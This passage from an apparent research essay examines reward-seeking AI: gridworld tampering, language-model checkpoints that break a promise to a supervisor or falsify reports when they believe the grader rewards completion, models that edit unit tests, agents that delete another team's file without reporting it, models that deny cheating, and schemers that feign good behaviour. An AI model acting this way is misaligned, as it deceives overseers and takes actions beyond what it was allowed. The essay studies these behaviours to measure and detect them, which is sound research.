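Some agents also had an action that reset all the needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs with this action solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. An observer could easily conclude that the agents preferred feeling satisfied to solving the task.

Metoyer found that the training reward favours solving the task even when the reset is available, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. No agent can earn more than 0.75 without solving the task, and on each of 200 layouts he found a solution that earns more than that. In a simplified grid, the best policy presses the reset once or twice and then goes to the goal. The trained agents' choices instead stayed close to random, as one would expect if they had learned very little. In a related experiment, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a free reset cut the number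 of solved runs from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20, but late in training the agents pressed it on only 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for random choice.

The reset probably interferes with learning. At the start, picking up the key reduces one need from 0.5 to 0 and gives a reward of about 0.25. Just after a reset, it gives almost no reward. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about once in seven steps, so it rarely has a need left for the key to relieve. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for each press made every run succeed. Whatever the mechanism, these agents are poor evidence for observation-valuing, since an agent that pursued its reward would have solved the task.

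Gaps between visible and hidden scores can mislead in a similar way. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rebuilt the gridworlds as text and gave them to language models without explaining the rules or the rewards. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini averaged a visible score of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41. Çağatan and Zhao read this gap as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. But the highest possible visible score was about 55, so the model was under the bucket only a small part of the time, and a model that wandered might get a similar score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures, so it apparently never used the bucket, but it didn't water many plants either.

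Another gridworld shows that visible and hidden scores can differ without any exploitation. A short cut crosses a square that carries a 30-point penalty if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. GPT-5-mini's visible score was 14.7 points above its hidden score, close to the 15-point gap expected for an agent that always takes the short cut. The models took it whether or not the supervisor was present, so they were not exploiting the supervisor's absence, unlike Leike and colleagues' trained agents, which had learned to use the short cut when nobody was watching.

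Çağatan and Zhao also read the models' reasoning and found a mistake that the scores did not show. In a test of whether agents try to avoid shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect safety score because it mistook the shutdown square for something to collect and walked into it.

Language models make the missing test much easier to run, because an experimenter can tell them what the bucket does. Çağatan and Zhao tried something like this with a boat race in which a model can earn points by stepping back and forth on one square instead of completing laps. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so its earlier low score was partly due to not guessing what they wanted. If a model knew that the bucket only changes its view, had nothing to gain from a high visible score except the score itself, and still put the bucket on, its behavior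 would be much harder to explain as a habit or a misunderstanding.

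## Language models that track the grader instead of the task

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a *grader* scores each attempt. The grader may be a set of tests that a program has to pass, a second model that predicts people's judgements, or a person. If the task is to fix a bug, the model gets its reward when the tests pass. They pass if the model fixes the bug, but they may also pass if it edits the tests. Two models could therefore earn the same reward throughout training even if one's goal is to fix the bug and the other's is to get its work past the grader.

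The choice between the task and the grader resembles the tank agent's choice between the water and the gauge, except that the model usually doesn't see the grader's verdict. It submits its answer, and the score goes to the training algorithm. A coding agent that runs the tests itself is an exception, because it sees their results. A verdict the model can't see is like a gauge the tank agent can't read, so evidence that a model pursues such verdicts is not evidence that it would feed itself false inputs.

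Most of the reasoning about the tank still applies, with the grader's scoring rule in place of O(o|s), but the tank agent knows how its gauge works, whereas a language model has to guess what its grader rewards.

### Models that mention their graders

Researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research define *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). In their definition, a model is reward-seeking if it has some notion of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards, and they treat this as a matter of degree. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor after release. A simulated boat that goes round in circles to collect points doesn't count, because it has no concept of a grader. This is consistent with Turner's argument that agents can collect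 reward without pursuing it.

Some models show this tendency openly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data beside the request shows a grader that rewards even ones. The model, a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved late in training), reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so some of those actions occurred without any mention of it.

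Researchers can also look for grader awareness inside the model. Anthropic's monitor of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never did. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the training reward. A commenter under *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a post by Højmark's team, quotes Anthropic's description of these effects as mostly superficial. They concerned habits of style and presentation that graders favour.

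A model can be aware of a grader without trying to satisfy it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) separates the two in requests where the user claims to be one of the model's graders. A second model reads the first one's private reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader, whether it treats the grader as a reason to comply, and whether it suspects a test. But a model's stated reasoning may not match what it then does, and a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues therefore look for a test that depends only on behaviour.

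### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reversing the gauge was informative because it changed the outcomes the tank agent expected from its actions. An experimenter who can change those expectations directly doesn't need to touch the gauge. Suppose one copy of the agent believes that the gauge works and another believes that it is reversed, and neither has tape. With β = 5, the observation-valuing agent fills the tank with probability 0.62 if it thinks the gauge works and 0.03 if it thinks the gauge is reversed. The difference of 0.59 comes entirely from its interest in the reading. The state-valuing agent fills the tank with probability 0.73 either way.

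Writing the grader's preference into the prompt is a poor way to change a language model's beliefs, because capable models recognise the set-up as a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that. In another, the model thought the grader's stated preference was a trap. A model that reasons this way gives the same answer as an aligned model, but does so to get reward.

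Højmark and colleagues instead gave the model its beliefs through training. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which the grader prefers, for example, list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. Another language model expanded each description into about 4,600 invented articles, memos and papers, and the researchers trained the model on them. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how an AI responds to it, so the model cannot copy the behaviour from them.

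Changing only the grader's preference gave misleading results. In an early experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU law that required list comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and wrote list comprehensions. The researchers call this *belief transfer*. A model whose only goal is to serve its users could similarly adopt the grader's preferences by treating them as evidence of what users like.

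They therefore set the grader against an opponent. One copy of the model reads that the grader (G) prefers feature f and that another authority (D) prefers its opposite, ¬f. A second copy reads the reverse. With R standing for the share of outputs that have feature f, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows the other authority, and 0 for one that ignores both. For most comparisons, the researchers measure the gap in log-odds instead, so that features that are already very rare or very common can still show a large effect.

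### Results from the o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The main results concern three coding style choices with no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and handling errors gracefully or letting the program fail. The grader's preferences were paired against those of the users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented EU law. Covering every pairing, feature and direction required training 36 copies of each checkpoint.

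Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader during training, whichever authority it conflicted with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems but much less certain on some longer tasks.

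The more striking experiment tests honesty. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but it gets access only if it promises a supervisor never to use the tool. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set swaps the two preferences. The table shows how often different kinds of model would be expected to break the promise, and how often the o3 checkpoints did.

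| Model | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | Always | Never |
| Follows the leadership | Never | Always |
| Cares only about finishing the task | Always | Always |
| Cares only about its promises | Never | Never |
| Early o3 checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late o3 checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint nearly matches the first row. Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied its odds of breaking the promise by about 68, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint. Its behaviour is also evidence against it obeying the developer, since it broke the promise mostly when it believed the leadership objected.

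The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion barely changed its behaviour. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty almost stopped the lying. Both results are what one would expect if the model already assumed that finishing the task is rewarded. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises to well below the original rate, perhaps because reading so much about honesty made it more prominent.

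In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint writes that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and that the grader would not pass an honest report of failure because the unit tests would fail. It then makes the promise and uses the tool. A second test, in which the model faces a penalty unless it falsifies a report to a regulator, gave the same pattern, with a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

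### Checks with known answers

A method that always pointed to the grader would also produce most of these results. To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right target for all three. For example, when the grader preferred list comprehensions and the users preferred loops, the gap for the grader-pleasing model was 81 percentage points.

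The user-pleasing model did worse, with an average gap on the other three coding tests that leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. This is plausible, because the model did move towards the users compared with the original. But it also means that the method has clearly recovered the right target only where that target was easy to instil.

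Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that counted as solved when the unit tests passed, and both models learned to edit the tests. In the list-comprehension experiment, the gap in the grader's favour, averaged over the three opponents, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already judged that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly. The documents never mention editing tests, so the result suggests that gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

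### What could go wrong with the method

Both the planted beliefs and the preference that the method is meant to measure have to survive the training that installs the beliefs. Before reading any documents, the three models with known targets acted for their own target in 67% to 72% of test cases. Afterwards, they did so in 37% to 46%, although each still favoured its target about three times as often as either alternative. Because the training weakens the preference, the method will tend to understate it.

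Preferences also affected what the models remembered. The leadership-pleasing model had read that EU law prefers list comprehensions and that the leadership prefers loops. It was right only 27% of the time when asked what EU law prefers, while a copy that had read only the EU law documents was right every time. In some wrong answers, the model recalled both preferences and then reasoned about which answer the leadership would like.

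A model that remembers only the grader's preference is not choosing between the grader and the leadership. It may assume that everyone shares the grader's preference, which would make belief transfer a possible explanation again. In one published transcript, the late o3 checkpoint recalls that the grader likes single quotes and doesn't mention that the leadership likes double ones. When asked directly, though, all four o3 checkpoints remembered both preferences well, with no consistent trend over training. Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation for why the gap grew, though it could still inflate it.

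The documents might change the model's behaviour by some route other than its beliefs about the grader. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training on documents about a model's tendency to cheat can make the model cheat more or less, even if the documents contain no demonstrations. This is a bigger concern for Højmark and colleagues' honesty documents than for those about quotation marks, because the honesty documents describe situations much like the test itself. But the early and late checkpoints were trained on the same documents, so the wording alone cannot explain why the late one responded much more strongly.

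On the missing safety training, the commenter under *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* would expect a safety-trained model to favour the leadership's wishes, but points out that gpt-oss-120b had safety training and still leaned towards the grader. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so they don't show how strong the tendency to favour the grader is in released models doing long pieces of work.

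Another commenter asked whether the method works only because no developer has yet trained models to distrust such documents. One of the researchers answered that fake documents may stop working as models get better at noticing false information, and that current models could probably learn to spot planted facts. Højmark and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found no clear case of a model doubting the documents. A model that noticed they were fake could hide its preference for the grader, so a gap of zero from a more capable model would be hard to interpret.

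A gap of zero could also come from a model that has learned its grader's preferences so thoroughly that it no longer reasons about the grader. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that tracks the model's confidence that its current approach will succeed. Activity along this direction is higher for correct code than for corrupted code, and increasing it makes the model less likely to stop and correct itself. The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word when choosing from a list. After training, the preferred word scored highest on this measure in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When the researchers told some of these models to use their preferred word in variable names, the models also wrote fewer comments in their code, as if they were more confident in it.

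Training can thus change what a model treats as success without making it represent who is judging. The direction alone can't show what success means to the model, because Jiang and colleagues found it in a game where a user's approval was the only sign of success. Such a model would repeat its grader's errors, but new beliefs about the grader would not change its behaviour.

### Approval as an end or a means

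A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or because approval helps it avoid modification or gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition doesn't distinguish these two motives. Their method can't either, because changing a model's belief about what the grader rewards changes its best action in the same way under both motives. The same difficulty arose with the tank agent when an operator shut down the station after an "empty" reading.

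Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives that would look almost the same in training. One model wants reward on the current episode. Another wants to keep influencing how AI systems behave after release, even if it gets less reward. A *schemer* has another long-term goal and behaves well so that developers will keep using it. When a grader observes their behavior and its verdict affects their future, all three should do what the grader rewards.

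Redwood Research suggests an *honest test* to tell them apart, similar to the tape experiment but with the grader in place of the gauge. Developers truthfully offer the model full control of its own training process in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model can work out that this may stop the developers from releasing it. A model that cares only about the current reward should do so anyway, while one that wants lasting influence should decline.

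The test works only if the model trusts the offer. Suppose honest work would earn it a reward of 0.5, and seizing control would earn 1 if the offer is genuine and 0 if the developers step in. A reward-seeking model then takes the offer only if it thinks the offer is more than 50% likely to be genuine. Developers could raise that estimate by building a reputation for honesty. If they instead train the model not to take such offers, it may learn to disbelieve them and pass the test while still seeking reward. A model that wants the task done for its own sake should also decline, so a refusal doesn't distinguish it from one that wants influence.

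Højmark and colleagues' method could address the same question if the documents also described the consequences of the grader's verdicts. A model that pursues approval as a means to something else should stop following a grader whose verdicts no longer affect training or release, whereas one that pursues approval for its own sake should continue. The exception is a model whose goal is the reward the training algorithm uses, because a verdict that never reaches the algorithm is no longer that reward.

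### How often models cheat

Several organisations now measure cheating directly. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, eight of which are in the table. The figures for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's news report on the same results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

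| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences are far too large to be noise, and they should matter to anyone choosing an agent for unsupervised work. But they don't show which models track the grader most closely. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test counts tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished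 without reporting it. An agent whose only goal was to free up space would do that whether or not anybody was scoring it.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, a model proves it has solved a task by finding a hidden string of characters called a flag. A model that finds the flag on the internet appears to have solved the task when it has not. Each model had 475 runs. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and that the institute suspects training methods.

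When asked about what they had done, the models often failed to admit it, and fewer than half of the answers called the rule-breaking wrong. This is also weak evidence about motive, since a model might deny cheating because it wants the questioner's approval or because it misunderstood the rules. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, the institute itself warns that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive. In one run, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model kept trying until it wrote code that contacted outside internet services and set off an alarm. A model that wanted the flag for the grader's verdict might persist like this, but so might one that was determined to solve the problem.

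Low rates are just as ambiguous. One copy of the late o3 checkpoint, which believed that the grader rewarded honesty, broke its promise only 9% of the time, while an otherwise identical copy broke it 87% of the time. A benchmark that tested only the first copy would have made it look fairly trustworthy. A model that rarely cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios may aim to do the tasks properly, or it may have learned that graders now check for cheating.

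Better detection makes the rates more reliable but will not remove this ambiguity. Human inspectors and model judges both miss cheating, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to coding tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent exploits one. It also varies how much the prompt reveals about the loophole, to test whether a warning about known tricks prevents unknown ones. This changes what the agent knows about the rules, but to learn about its motive, researchers could run the same tasks on two copies of a model, one that believes the scorer penalises loopholes and one that believes the scorer rewards them while the users object. An agent that wants the task done properly should leave the loophole alone in both cases.
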